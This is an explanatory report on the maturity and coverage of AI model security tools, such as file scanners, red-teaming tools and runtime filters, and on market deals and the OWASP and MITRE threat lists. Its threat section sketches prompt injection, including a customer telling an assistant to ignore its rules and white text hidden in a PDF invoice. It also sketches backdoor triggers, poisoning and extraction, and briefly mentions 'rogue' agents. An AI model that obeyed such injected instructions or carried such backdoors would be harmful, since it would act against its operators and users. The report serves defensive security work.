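# AI model security tools: how mature they are and what they leave uncovered

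## What are AI model security tools, and what threats do they address?

AI model security tools are products and free software that protect AI models from attack. Some test a model or scan the file that holds it, while others filter or monitor what goes in and out while people use it. Products that use AI to defend ordinary computers, such as antivirus software with a machine-learning detector, belong to a different field. Zeltser's *Making Sense of Security for AI* calls protecting models "security for AI" and using AI for defense "AI for security". The two fields overlap because the detector inside an antivirus product is itself a model that attackers try to fool.

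AI models need their own security tools because they learn their behavior from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. An attacker who controls some of the data can change a model's behavior without breaking into any system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks of this kind and leaves attacks on the surrounding servers and networks to conventional cybersecurity. Many commercial tools also look for model files that contain malware, a long-standing problem with other types of file.

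### Models, files and hubs

A predictive model classifies, scores or forecasts from input data, such as the software a bank uses to score each card payment for fraud. A generative model produces text, images, audio or code, as a chatbot does when it drafts a letter. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through connected software tools, such as a travel assistant that searches for flights, checks the user's calendar and pays for the ticket.

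Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications, though generative models get most of the attention. The boundary between the two is loose, since a language model can do a predictive job such as judging whether a review is favorable. An agent has all the weaknesses of the language model inside it, plus those of its tools, memory and links to other agents.

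Developers build models with a framework, a software library such as PyTorch, Keras or scikit-learn. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output. The framework then saves the weights, often with a description of the model's structure, to a model file that other people can load to run the model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, lists ONNX, HDF5, pickle, PyTorch and TensorFlow files among the common formats. A file in pickle, a Python format, can run code when someone loads it.

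People share saved models on model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face. Few organizations could do without such outside sources. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a large language model costs so much that most organizations will run someone else's. These organizations will have little or no means of judging the risk.

### Where each threat arises

An online shop might download an open language model from a hub and fine-tune it, which means training it further, on past customer emails. The shop might then use the model to draft replies and to flag refund requests that look fraudulent.

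The first threat is poisoning, which means tampering with training data or model weights to change how the model behaves. Someone may have planted text on web pages that the original developer collected, or a fraudster may send the shop hundreds of emails, hoping they will be used in the next round of fine-tuning. Poisoning has happened in practice. In 2016, Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with Twitter users, less than 24 hours after launch. Around the same time, Vassilev and colleagues report, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter.

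Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and routine accuracy checks usually reveal it. A backdoor is much harder to notice because it changes the model's behavior only when a chosen trigger is present. In BadNets, the first published attack of this type, researchers in 2017 added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class the researchers had picked. A backdoor might make the shop's model approve every refund request that contains a certain odd phrase and treat all other requests normally. The shop can't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor that came with the downloaded model, because researchers have designed some that survive retraining of a model's last few layers.

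The downloaded file can also contain malicious code that runs on the shop's computer when an engineer loads it, perhaps to steal passwords, while the model itself handles every email correctly. Backdoored models also occur in files free of harmful code. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for both cases, but anyone choosing a tool has to distinguish them, because a search for harmful code will not find a backdoor in the weights.

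Once a model is in use, attackers can reach it through its inputs. Evasion means altering an input so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a fraudster might reword a refund request until the model lets it pass. Researchers showed in 2004 that spam filters were vulnerable to evasion, and others later fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Real attackers often use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Among these, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to fool it, using techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring an image.

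Using a model to draft replies exposes the shop to prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in the model's input to make it act against its operator's or user's wishes. A customer might write that the assistant must ignore its rules and promise a full refund. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, web page or tool result, for instance as white text in a PDF invoice that the shop's software passes to the model. In that case, the person using the system is usually a victim who does not know an attack is under way.

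A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. Prompt injection makes a model act against the wishes of whoever runs or uses the application. People often treat the two as one category. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security, includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt injection test. A vendor's figure for "prompt attacks blocked" can therefore count jailbreaks, prompt injections, or both.

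Some attackers want the model itself. In model extraction, they copy its function by querying it many times. For example, they send thousands of refund requests, record each verdict and train an imitation on the results. Vassilev and colleagues say that this method can't produce an exact copy but can produce an imitation of similar quality. Attackers often use the imitation to practice evasion in private. They can also steal the weights without querying the model, by copying the fine-tuned file from the shop's server, which gives them the exact model. Good access controls on the server help against theft but don't stop extraction, because its queries look like ordinary customer traffic.

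The model can also leak its training data. The shop's old emails contain names, addresses and complaints, and a model may memorize passages and repeat them. A membership inference attack reveals only whether a particular record was in the training set, but that is a serious breach if the set came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Kressel and colleagues therefore propose a strict rule that if exposure to sensitive information has changed a model, its owner should treat the model as sensitive information too.

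Unsafe output handling is a fault in the software around the model. If the shop's website displays drafted replies without checking them, and an attacker gets the model to include a script in one, the script runs in an employee's browser. Web developers have dealt with this kind of flaw for decades, and their usual remedy, treating the text as untrusted, works here too.

These threats become more serious if the shop lets the model pay refunds on its own. The system is then an agent, and a successful injection moves money instead of producing a bad draft for an employee to catch. OWASP also lists threats that don't arise in a single exchange with a chatbot, such as false entries in an agent's long-term memory and agents that misuse authority delegated by another agent.

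### The classes of tools

Six classes of tools address these threats.

| Tool class | What it does | Threats it is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| File scanner | Inspects a saved model for harmful code before anyone loads it | Malicious files |
| Attack library for predictive models | Supplies ready-made attacks that developers run against their own models | Evasion, poisoning, extraction, membership inference |
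| Red-teaming tool | Sends attacks to a model or application and records which succeed | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage |
| Runtime filter (vendors often say "guardrail") | Checks inputs or outputs while a model is in use and blocks some of them | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, sensitive data in output |
| Posture management | Finds an organization's models, datasets and AI services and checks how they are set up | Forgotten or badly configured systems, exposed weights |
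| Agent permission tool | Limits which tools and data an agent can use | Harm that follows a successful injection |

Attack libraries and red-teaming tools show developers where a system fails, but someone still has to fix it. Runtime filters and permission tools act during an attack. Filters are meant to recognize the attack. Permission tools are designed on the assumption that some attacks will get through, so they restrict what those attacks can achieve.

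### The public threat lists

Vendors usually describe their coverage by citing one of a few public lists. The lists serve different purposes, so a tool that matches one well may match another poorly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, by Vassilev and colleagues, to provide a vocabulary for describing attacks. The report sorts them first by whether they target predictive or generative AI, then by whether the attacker wants to damage the system's availability, the integrity of its output, or privacy. For generative models, it adds misuse. It gives each attack a definition and an identifying number, and describes known defenses and their limits. It covers predictive models more fully than the other lists do. Compliance is voluntary, and NIST does not certify products against the report.

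MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, built ATLAS to describe how attackers operate. The July 2026 version lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's aims at successive stages, such as reconnaissance or data theft. Each tactic includes techniques, the methods for achieving that aim. MITRE labels every technique by the kind of system it applies to and the strength of the evidence for it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define the lowest evidence label, "feasible", as shown to work in a research or academic setting; the higher labels are "demonstrated" and "realized". Security teams use the catalog to reconstruct attacks and plan defenses. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and looked for techniques that many attacks depend on, since blocking those is most effective.

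ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. By August 2026, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) counted 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques. New versions now come out monthly (Cunningham and Dotter, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, 2026), so a vendor's comparison of its product with ATLAS goes out of date within months. Covering a high percentage of the techniques would also be an odd goal, because one of them is reading the victim's published research, which no scanner or filter can prevent.

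OWASP's lists are rankings, meant to tell developers and security teams what to worry about first. OWASP (2026) released the current Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026 (LLM stands for large language model). Prompt injection is still in first place, SC Media reports, followed by sensitive information disclosure and by excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires. The other seven are:

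- supply chain risks
- data and model poisoning
- unbounded consumption, or runaway use of computing resources
- misinformation
- exposure of hidden context, such as the operator's instructions to the model
- weaknesses in the databases from which a model retrieves documents
- improper output handling

OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, covers risks such as hijacked goals and rogue agents. CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?* describes this list and the LLM Top 10 as companions to be used together.

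Some threats have no separate entry on OWASP's LLM list. OWASP dropped model theft in the 2025 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories in a new order. The list has never covered evasion of predictive models, so a product could address all ten entries without protecting a bank's fraud detector.

### Coverage and error rates

A tool's coverage is the set of model types, frameworks, file formats and threats it handles at all. A prompt filter is useless for a fraud detector that takes in rows of numbers, and a scanner written for PyTorch files may not be able to open a Keras one. Zeltser and Sounil Yu drew up a grid of eight kinds of AI asset against six security functions. Zeltser advises vendors to name the cells their product addresses and not to claim broad coverage. OWASP similarly asks testers to report every threat category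 they left untested as a finding.

Even an honest statement of coverage only describes what a tool is for. How well the tool works has to be measured, and for file scanners this requires three figures.

Suppose an engineer submits ten model files, six harmless and four malicious. The scanner finishes eight but cannot read the format of the other two, one harmless and one malicious. Its scanning coverage, the share of submitted files for which it completes the analysis and returns a verdict, is 80 percent. It flags one of the five harmless files it finished, a false-positive rate of 20 percent, and passes one of the three malicious files it finished, a false-negative rate of 33 percent. If the engineer assumes the unread files are safe and loads them too, two of the four malicious files get through, a failure rate of 50 percent in practice that the scanner's own error rates do not show.

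Small false-positive rates can also mislead. On a hub with 10,000 files, ten of them malicious, a scanner that catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will raise about 110 alarms that someone has to investigate, and about 100 of them will be false. A vendor's accuracy figure is of little use without the false-positive and false-negative rates, because a scanner that flagged nothing would be right about 99.9 percent of the same files.

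## How mature is the market?

In a mature market for security tools, product categories have settled, so buyers can compare similar products. Independent laboratories test the products, and vendors publish their prices. Products seldom change owners, and someone keeps their code up to date. Antivirus software for home computers meets nearly all of these criteria, but AI model security falls short on most of them despite heavy investment.

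Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expects organizations to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83 percent more than in 2025. It forecasts almost $4.8 billion for 2027 and almost $7.7 billion for 2028. These totals include products that do little to protect models, such as software that controls which chatbots employees may use.

### Product categories

Gartner divides the market into four main areas, but nearly half of the spending falls outside all four.

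| Segment | What it broadly covers | 2026 spending | 2027 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | AI applications that an organization builds or runs | $508 million | $851 million |
| AI usage control | How employees use AI services | $433 million | $749 million |
| AI governance platforms | Records of AI systems and checks against policy | $275 million | $462 million |
| AI gateways | Checkpoints for requests to AI models | $251 million | $429 million |
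| Other | Everything else | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |

Gartner calls AI application security the largest category, but "other" is 2.7 times as large. The segments also don't match the kinds of tool an engineer would look for. File scanners, attack libraries and red-teaming tools have no rows of their own, so the figures don't show how much organizations spend on any of them.

Individual products are hard to classify too. Fiddler AI, a startup, sells software for overseeing agents. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it first as a platform on which developers test agents before launch, then as a filter that blocks malicious prompts and harmful output. *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) presents it mainly as a monitor that traces an agent's decisions and keeps records for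 auditors. The product does all of this, so a buyer who only wants a runtime filter has to compare one part of Fiddler with the whole of another product.

### Changes of ownership

The largest deal with a confirmed price is Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, a startup with a file scanner, a red-teaming tool and runtime filters. Palo Alto Networks became known for firewalls and now sells most kinds of security product. The deal closed on July 22, 2025, and the company's annual report lists the price as $634.5 million, nearly all in cash (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). That price excludes about $79 million in share awards that Protect AI's staff earn through future work.

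These are large sums for a small market. Gartner's growth figures imply that organizations worldwide spent about $280 million on AI application security in 2025. Palo Alto Networks paid more than twice that for one vendor, a price that only expected future sales could justify.

Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) announced that Protect AI's technology would go into Prisma AIRS, a platform that combines model scanning, posture management, red teaming, runtime protection and agent security. Protect AI's chief executive joined Palo Alto Networks to lead product work on the platform. Palo Alto Networks has since also bought Portkey, which makes an AI gateway.

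CrowdStrike, known for protecting laptops and servers, has also turned to acquisitions. In September 2025, it announced its purchase of Pangea, an AI security startup (CrowdStrike, 2025). On November 2, 2026, it announced agreements to buy Fiddler and Dreadnode. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, Otto notes, but the Wall Street Journal put them at $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode. Dreadnode makes a red-teaming tool that runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents. CrowdStrike expects both deals to close in the quarter that ends in January 2027. Fiddler will then become a CrowdStrike product called Falcon Observe, and Dreadnode's findings will feed into Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's existing agent security product.

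The buyers include both security companies and other software companies. Fortinet, a firewall maker, has made a deal to buy Virtue AI, and Anaconda, which distributes Python software to data scientists, has made one to buy Enkrypt AI. Bloomberg Government's *Google Partner Tenex Raises $250 Million for AI Security Tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, which makes a popular open-source red-teaming tool.

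A vendor bought by a rich company is less likely to run out of money, but customers who chose it as a small specialist may find at renewal that its product is sold only as part of a platform they don't want. Gartner expects larger security companies to buy more of the many startups now entering application security and usage control.

### Which products will last

In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), KuppingerCole analyst Jonathan Care says he expects cloud security platforms, data security platforms or developers' own build systems to absorb model file scanning, AI bills of materials (inventories of the models, datasets and software in an AI system) and most posture management. He says standalone prompt-injection detection is "on borrowed time" and that gateways and model providers' own filters will absorb it.

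Care compares AI security to fraud detection, where vendors first sold separate tools, such as one to recognize a customer's device and another to apply rules. A real market formed when buyers realized they had to combine the signals from these tools and decide on each transaction as it happened. He thinks the AI security product that survives will likewise decide, moment by moment, what an agent may do and on whose behalf.

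The forecast is plausible for file scanning. A scan is one step in a process that another system already manages, such as downloading a model or releasing an application. Scanners can also be small. The source package for ModelScan, Protect AI's free scanner, is 33 kilobytes. Palo Alto Networks has already done with Protect AI's scanner roughly what Care predicts. The three deals he cites as evidence show that platforms are absorbing startups, but they are less relevant because they don't involve scanners or prompt filters. Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono and Check Point "moved on" Cyata, all to control the identities and permissions of agents and other software.

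Absorption would also leave some users without these tools. An organization that runs an open model on its own servers has no model provider to filter its prompts. A team too small to buy a cloud security platform won't get the scanner inside it. Vendors may also put less work into a feature than into a standalone product, because customers rarely leave a platform over one weak feature.

Investors are still backing specialists. HiddenLayer (2026) announced on September 2, 2026, that it had raised $100 million in a round led by Delta-v Capital, with Microsoft's venture fund taking part. The company was founded in 2022 and covers predictive models, generative models and agents. SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* puts its total funding at more than $155 million. A month earlier, Zenity (2026), which specializes in securing agents, had announced a $125 million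 round. Both rounds fit a wider pattern that Zorz and Care discuss, in which funding rose by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026 while the number of deals fell.

HiddenLayer's investors, who have a financial interest in the argument, say that conventional security tools were made for code and infrastructure, not for models. They also point to demand. HiddenLayer says its annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in a year and that it signed more than 50 new platform customers. It doesn't disclose the revenue itself, so it could still be a small business despite that growth.

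A better argument for independence than growth is that a specialist can support whichever clouds and models its customers use, whereas a platform owner has reasons to favor its own. A specialist can also test a model without worrying about harming a business relationship with the company that made it. Neither advantage rules out a later sale, and large funding rounds often come before one.

HiddenLayer's plans for the money partly support Care's view. The company intends to spend it on monitoring agents while they run and on securing AI coding tools, which is close to where he expects a lasting product. File scanning remains part of its platform but isn't among the priorities the company announced.

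### Free tools after their makers were bought

Protect AI made two of the better-known free tools. ModelScan is a file scanner, and LLM Guard is a runtime filter for language models. Palo Alto Networks now owns both, and their licenses let anyone copy and change the code.

| | ModelScan | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|
| License | Apache 2.0 | MIT |
| Latest release | 0.8.8, out by May 2026 | 0.3.16, May 19, 2025 (still the latest in June 2026) |
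| Last repository update, as of March 2026 | February 18, 2026 | December 15, 2025 |
| Open issues, March 2026 | 36 | 18 |
| Proposed changes awaiting a decision, March 2026 | 13 | 16 |

ModelScan has been updated since the acquisition. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI security tools, dates version 0.8.7 to September 10, 2025, seven weeks after the deal closed, and at least one more release followed. But maintenance is limited. Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the package description for version 0.8.8, lists support for Python 3.9 to 3.12 but not 3.13, which came out in October 2024.

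LLM Guard is in worse shape. Its last release came two months before the deal closed, and pepy.tech's download-count page, *llm-guard*, still listed it as the newest more than a year later. The page showed almost 270,000 downloads in the previous 30 days. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of users must be much smaller, but many applications probably still rely on a filter that predates a year of new attacks.

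Another security company, Akto, has published akto-llm-guard on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package has the same description as LLM Guard, and its version number, 0.3.17, is the next after Protect AI's last release. The MIT license allows this, and a maintained copy could be useful. But anyone who installs it is trusting Akto, and has reason to check what Akto changed.

Protect AI's GitHub page shows that three of its other projects had gone quiet before the deal with Palo Alto Networks closed, so the dates don't support blaming Palo Alto Networks for the neglect. The collection of sample attacks last changed in October 2024, and the scanner for data scientists' notebooks and the AI bug-finding tool last changed in February 2025. Startups often release free tools to attract notice and then move on to products that earn money.

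Protect AI's package description for ModelScan recommends a paid scanner, Guardian, for access to its "latest scanners" and "broader model support". The free version therefore trails the paid one by design, and a test of Guardian is weak evidence of how ModelScan would perform. Popularity is also a poor guide to how well a tool is maintained. In March 2026, LLM Guard had four times as many GitHub stars (bookmarks that show users' interest in a project) as ModelScan, which was better maintained.

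Promptfoo's acquisition is more recent, and its buyer, OpenAI, makes models itself. Promptfoo's red-teaming tool has an MIT license, and the company has also released ModelAudit, a free file scanner that it says handles more than 40 formats. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it said it expected to keep building the open-source project. The greater worry is neutrality, because people use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors. If OpenAI ever biased the tests or stopped maintaining them, the license would allow others to continue from the existing code, but they would still need people to write new attacks.

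### Tests and prices

AI model security has no testing program with the standing of AV-TEST or AV-Comparatives, laboratories that regularly run antivirus products against the same samples and publish the results. Researchers have tested particular scanners and filters, but buyers have no current ranking that covers every serious product.

Vendors' announcements don't show how well their tools detect attacks. HiddenLayer's reports its growth, customers and 39 patents, and Palo Alto Networks' lists the functions of the combined platform, but neither gives a false-positive or false-negative rate. Fiddler says its filter adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks the filter stops. Gartner expects buyers to gain confidence as runtime protection and gateways become more reliable, which suggests that many don't have that confidence yet.

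Prices are often hard to find. Large cloud providers publish prices for their own filters, usually based on the amount of text checked, but specialists often ask customers to arrange a sales call. For example, Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought, promotes its Guardian scanner in its description of ModelScan without giving a price.

### What law and standards require

A legal requirement that specified what a product must do could force the market to mature, but the main texts do not yet contain one.

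Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attempts to alter their behavior. It requires measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't name prompt injection or specify any tool, test or pass mark, though it directs the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The obligation was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones it to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys.

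In the United States, NIST IR 8596, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is voluntary and describes results for organizations to aim for. Organizations choose the tools and decide how to test them.

Security teams can cite both texts when they ask for a budget, but neither text helps them choose between two products. A vendor that advertises "Article 15 compliance" is relying on its own interpretation of a general requirement.

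### Questions to ask before buying

Without tests and standards, buyers have to do more of the checking themselves. Zeltser, who maintains a catalog of AI security products with Sounil Yu, suggests five questions, based on ways products have differed from what their descriptions implied.

1. **Which AI asset does the product protect?** A network monitoring platform with a chatbot that helps analysts sort alerts fails here, because what it protects is an ordinary network.
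2. **Does it work on its own?** A switch inside a larger platform that sends model output through another company's safety filter does not. It may still be the right choice for someone who already has the platform, but anyone else would have to buy the platform to get it.
3. **Which functions are available now?** A product known only from a launch announcement and a web page offering a sales call fails this question. Falcon Observe was still a future product when CrowdStrike announced it. Palo Alto Networks' own announcement warns in its small print that unreleased features may arrive late or never, and advises customers to buy on the basis of what is generally available.
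4. **Does the organization already own it?** A newly branded package of functions that the customer already licenses fails. Acquisitions make this more common, because the buyer puts the startup's technology into products that its customers may already have. Another team in the same company may be running the tool under its old name.
5. **What evidence supports each claim?** An early startup with no public documentation, whose claims appear only in press coverage, fails until the customer has tried the product.

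Zeltser thinks a product that fails the fifth question can still be worth considering. An early customer can influence what a startup builds next, and some good products reach the market before anyone has written them up. He advises buyers to ask for the documentation and run a trial before relying on such a product. For a file scanner, the trial should include both harmless and malicious files in the formats the team uses.

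## Which threats do the tools cover on paper?

Two public maps give an overview of which threats have tools. Zeltser and Sounil Yu sort products by the AI asset they protect and use AI to check vendors' claims against public sources. OWASP compares ten open-source testing tools, threat by threat, using code repositories, documentation and community discussions. Neither map is based on tests of the tools.

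### The AI Defense Matrix Catalog

Zeltser and Yu's AI Defense Matrix is a grid with eight AI assets as rows and six security functions as columns. The functions come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. The AI Defense Matrix Catalog places products in the grid's 48 cells and listed 239 products in mid-2026. It includes only products that defend AI systems and are already available to customers, at least as a public preview.

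Zeltser calls each match between a product and a cell a coverage claim. A filter that blocks malicious prompts and also alerts security staff would have two claims, one for protecting runtime data and one for detecting attacks on it. Only 16 products have a single claim. These four assets have the most:

| Asset | What it includes | Main threats | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime AI data | Prompts, retrieved documents, agents' memory | Prompt injection, evasion, poisoned documents, tampering with memory | 244 |
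| AI orchestration tools | Software that connects a model to tools and data, with its plugins and operator instructions | Malicious plugins, injection through tools | 212 |
| AI agent identities | Agents' credentials and permissions | Unauthorized actions, misuse of delegated authority | 142 |
| AI model | The weights and records of where they came from | Extraction, evasion, poisoning, reconstruction of training data | 116 |

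The other four rows are the platforms that run models, AI-generated code, gateways and training data.

The columns are even more uneven. Protect has 312 claims, Detect 302 and Identify 202, but only nine products cover any part of Respond and only two cover Recover. Products in those last two columns include Hirundo, which makes a model "unlearn" unwanted data, and Rubrik Agent Cloud, which reverses an agent's actions. More than a quarter of the grid's 48 cells are empty.

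Claim counts make the market look fuller than it is. The 244 claims for runtime data come from just over 100 products. Zeltser also labels about a third of all claims "secondary" or "adjacent", meaning the product supports the function but wasn't mainly built for it.

The threats in the table come from Zeltser and Yu's *AI Defense Matrix*, which matches its rows to OWASP's threat list. The match is loose because one cell can hold products that deal with quite different threats. The fullest cell, Protect for runtime data, holds almost half the products. It includes both prompt injection defenses and data loss prevention, so a product that only removes card numbers from prompts can share the cell with an injection filter. In the training-data row, the Protect cell is for access control and the Detect cell is for finding poisoned data, so a product that limits who can open a dataset counts as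 coverage even if it can't tell whether someone has already poisoned the data.

An asset with an empty cell may still be defended. For three of the Respond and Recover cells, Zeltser and Yu recommend generic methods, such as restoring a platform as one would any other. Ordinary backup software can do that, but the Catalog leaves it out because it isn't specific to AI. It leaves out general governance software for the same reason, which partly explains why the Govern column has few entries.

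Between the mid-2026 count and November, Zeltser and Yu also renamed two rows and widened the orchestration row to include AI coding tools, so a later total for that row could rise even if no new products appeared. They may regroup the assets again, since Zeltser wrote in a post for SANS, a security training organization, that he and Yu weren't certain they had grouped the eight classes correctly.

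### Why products cluster

Zeltser thinks products are concentrated in the functions that depend more on technology than on people. He takes the idea from Yu's older grid for ordinary cybersecurity, where technology matters most in Identify and Protect, and reliance on people grows from Detect to Respond to Recover. On this view, the Respond and Recover columns are nearly empty because handling an incident takes staff who can judge what to do.

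The counts only roughly fit this. Identify should have among the most claims, but it has about a third fewer than Protect or Detect. Detect should have clearly fewer claims than Protect, but it has nearly as many, probably because products often package the two together. Zeltser notes that most runtime filters combine protection and detection.

Some of the missing functions also look easy to automate. The matrix's examples of Respond include revoking an agent's credentials, ending a session and disabling a plugin. Software can do each of these in seconds once a person or a rule triggers it.

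Weak demand may explain the empty Respond column at least as well as the idea that only people can respond. A company that has never had an incident with an AI agent has little reason to buy a tool for handling one. During 2026, companies disclosed a series of cases of "rogue" agents. That November, *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* (Alspach, 2026) named intervention when agents go astray as a key theme of the year's new products. If many of these products turn out to work, the column was empty because the market was young.

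Zeltser has a separate explanation for why some rows are so much fuller than others. Established vendors extended their existing products to cover AI-generated code and training data, which resemble the code and data they already protected, and this left less room for startups. Prompts, agents and models are less like anything these vendors already protected, and both startups and established firms have rushed to offer products for them.

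Budgets may also explain why so many products focus on prompts and agents. ETR (2026), a market research firm, surveyed 517 security leaders and found that protecting language models and other generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top budget priority. But other surveys suggest that most of the spending hasn't happened yet.

*My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals on how their organizations protect AI. The organizations most often used general security tools they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, controls they had built themselves, and lastly products made specifically for AI security. Runtime data, orchestration tools and agent identities, the three assets with the most claims in the Catalog, were the least likely to have a dedicated control. Anyone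 could answer the survey, so respondents were probably more interested in AI security than most, which makes the low use of specialized products more striking.

IANS, which advises security executives, reports similar results in *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026). It found that 66 percent of organizations had a dedicated AI policy, but only 19 percent had defenses against prompt injection and 16 percent did red teaming specific to AI.

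Vendors therefore seem to be responding to customers' worries, and to the spending they expect those worries to bring, rather than to what customers already spend. The assets that respondents to Zeltser's survey most often named as their main concern were runtime data and agent identities. Almost nobody named AI-generated code, although it was the asset they most often had.

Latio's *AI Security Market Report* (2025) sorts the market by user: IT staff control what employees share with AI, infrastructure teams check how AI systems are set up, and application security teams protect AI applications while they run. Security operations staff, who handle most incidents, appear only as users of AI for ordinary defense. Vendors may have built few response tools for AI because the teams that would use them weren't yet looking to buy any.

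### Ten open-source testing tools

The OWASP review is part of the AI Exchange, OWASP's free reference on AI threats and defenses. It compares five tools for predictive models and five for generative models against the same 15 threats. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, has the widest coverage.

| Tool | Model type | Input types | Threats ticked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Predictive | Text, images, audio, video, tables | Evasion, model poisoning during development, extraction, privacy inference |
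| Armory | Predictive | Text, images, audio, video, tables | Evasion, model poisoning during development, direct prompt injection |
| TextAttack | Predictive | Text | Evasion, model poisoning during development |
| Foolbox | Predictive | Text, images | Evasion |
| DeepSec | Predictive | Text, images | Evasion |
| PyRIT | Generative | Text | Evasion, direct prompt injection |
| garak | Generative | Text | Evasion, direct prompt injection |
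| Prompt Fuzzer | Generative | Text | Evasion, direct prompt injection |
| Guardrails | Generative | Text | Evasion, direct prompt injection |
| Promptfoo | Generative | Text | Evasion, indirect prompt injection |

"Privacy inference" here combines membership inference with model inversion, which means reconstructing training data from a model's output.

With ten tools and 15 threats, the full grid has 150 boxes, and OWASP ticked 21. Evasion has ten ticks, direct prompt injection five and model poisoning during development three. Extraction, privacy inference and indirect prompt injection have one each. Nine threats have none:

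- poisoning of training data
- tampering with a model already in use
- theft of a model during development
- theft of a deployed model's files
- leaks of training data
- leaks of what users type in
- sensitive data in a model's output
- denial of service
- output that carries an attack into other software, such as a script

Some of these blanks are unsurprising, since copying a model file from a server is an ordinary break-in and OWASP leaves conventional security testing out of this guide. Others are harder to excuse. OWASP names prompt injection, sensitive data in output, and unsafe output handling as three key threats to test for in generative models, but the last two have no ticks. OWASP describes the leak of sensitive data as a form of prompt injection, so a tool that tests for injection may still find some leaks.

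The ten ticks for evasion overstate how well the tools cover it, because the word refers to two kinds of test. In one, a tester searches for a small change to a picture that makes an image classifier mislabel it. In the other, a tester might reword or encode a malicious prompt until the filter in front of a chatbot misses it. OWASP calls the second kind "in essence an Evasion attack test on the detection mechanisms", which may be why all five generative tools have the tick, even though none of them would help a bank test its fraud detector.

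The bank also has few choices among the predictive tools. Only ART and Armory have ticks for tables of data, which a fraud detector uses as input. Only ART has ticks for scikit-learn and XGBoost, two libraries that developers commonly use to build such models, so even if ten tools appear to cover a threat, only one may cover it for a particular model.

### Errors and changes since 2024

OWASP says its review is accurate as of September 2024, although it dates several of the popularity figures to December. It advises readers to check later changes with each project. The review also contradicts itself in places:

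- **PyRIT and garak** have a tick only for text input, but both also have one for object detection, which requires images. PyRIT has another for speech recognition, which requires audio.
- **Armory** supports the Keras framework "natively" according to its description, but the Keras box is blank. One line gives it 26 contributors and another more than 40.
- **Guardrails** appears among the red-teaming tools, but its own description is "adding guardrails to large language models", which makes it mainly a runtime filter.
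- **Promptfoo** has ticks for evasion and indirect prompt injection, but the notes below them explain extraction and prompt injection. The note on extraction repeats ART's word for word, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

Promptfoo's row needs the most correction. It has no tick for direct prompt injection, although the review's notes describe a test for weaknesses in prompts. A second OWASP directory, *AI Security Landscape*, also lists the tool under prompt injection. Adding that tick would bring the total to 22. The review also calls Promptfoo's red-teaming code proprietary and names a community as the developer. Both details are out of date, given the MIT license and the deal with OpenAI.

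The list of threats is also out of date. OWASP's guide now includes tests for whether an agent can misuse its tools or pass an attack on to other agents. For systems that look up documents before answering, it recommends querying the document store directly with one customer's credentials to see whether the store returns another customer's files. If it does, the system fails the test, even if the model doesn't use those files. The table has no rows for these threats, so it can't show whether the ten tools cover them.

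### What a tick leaves out

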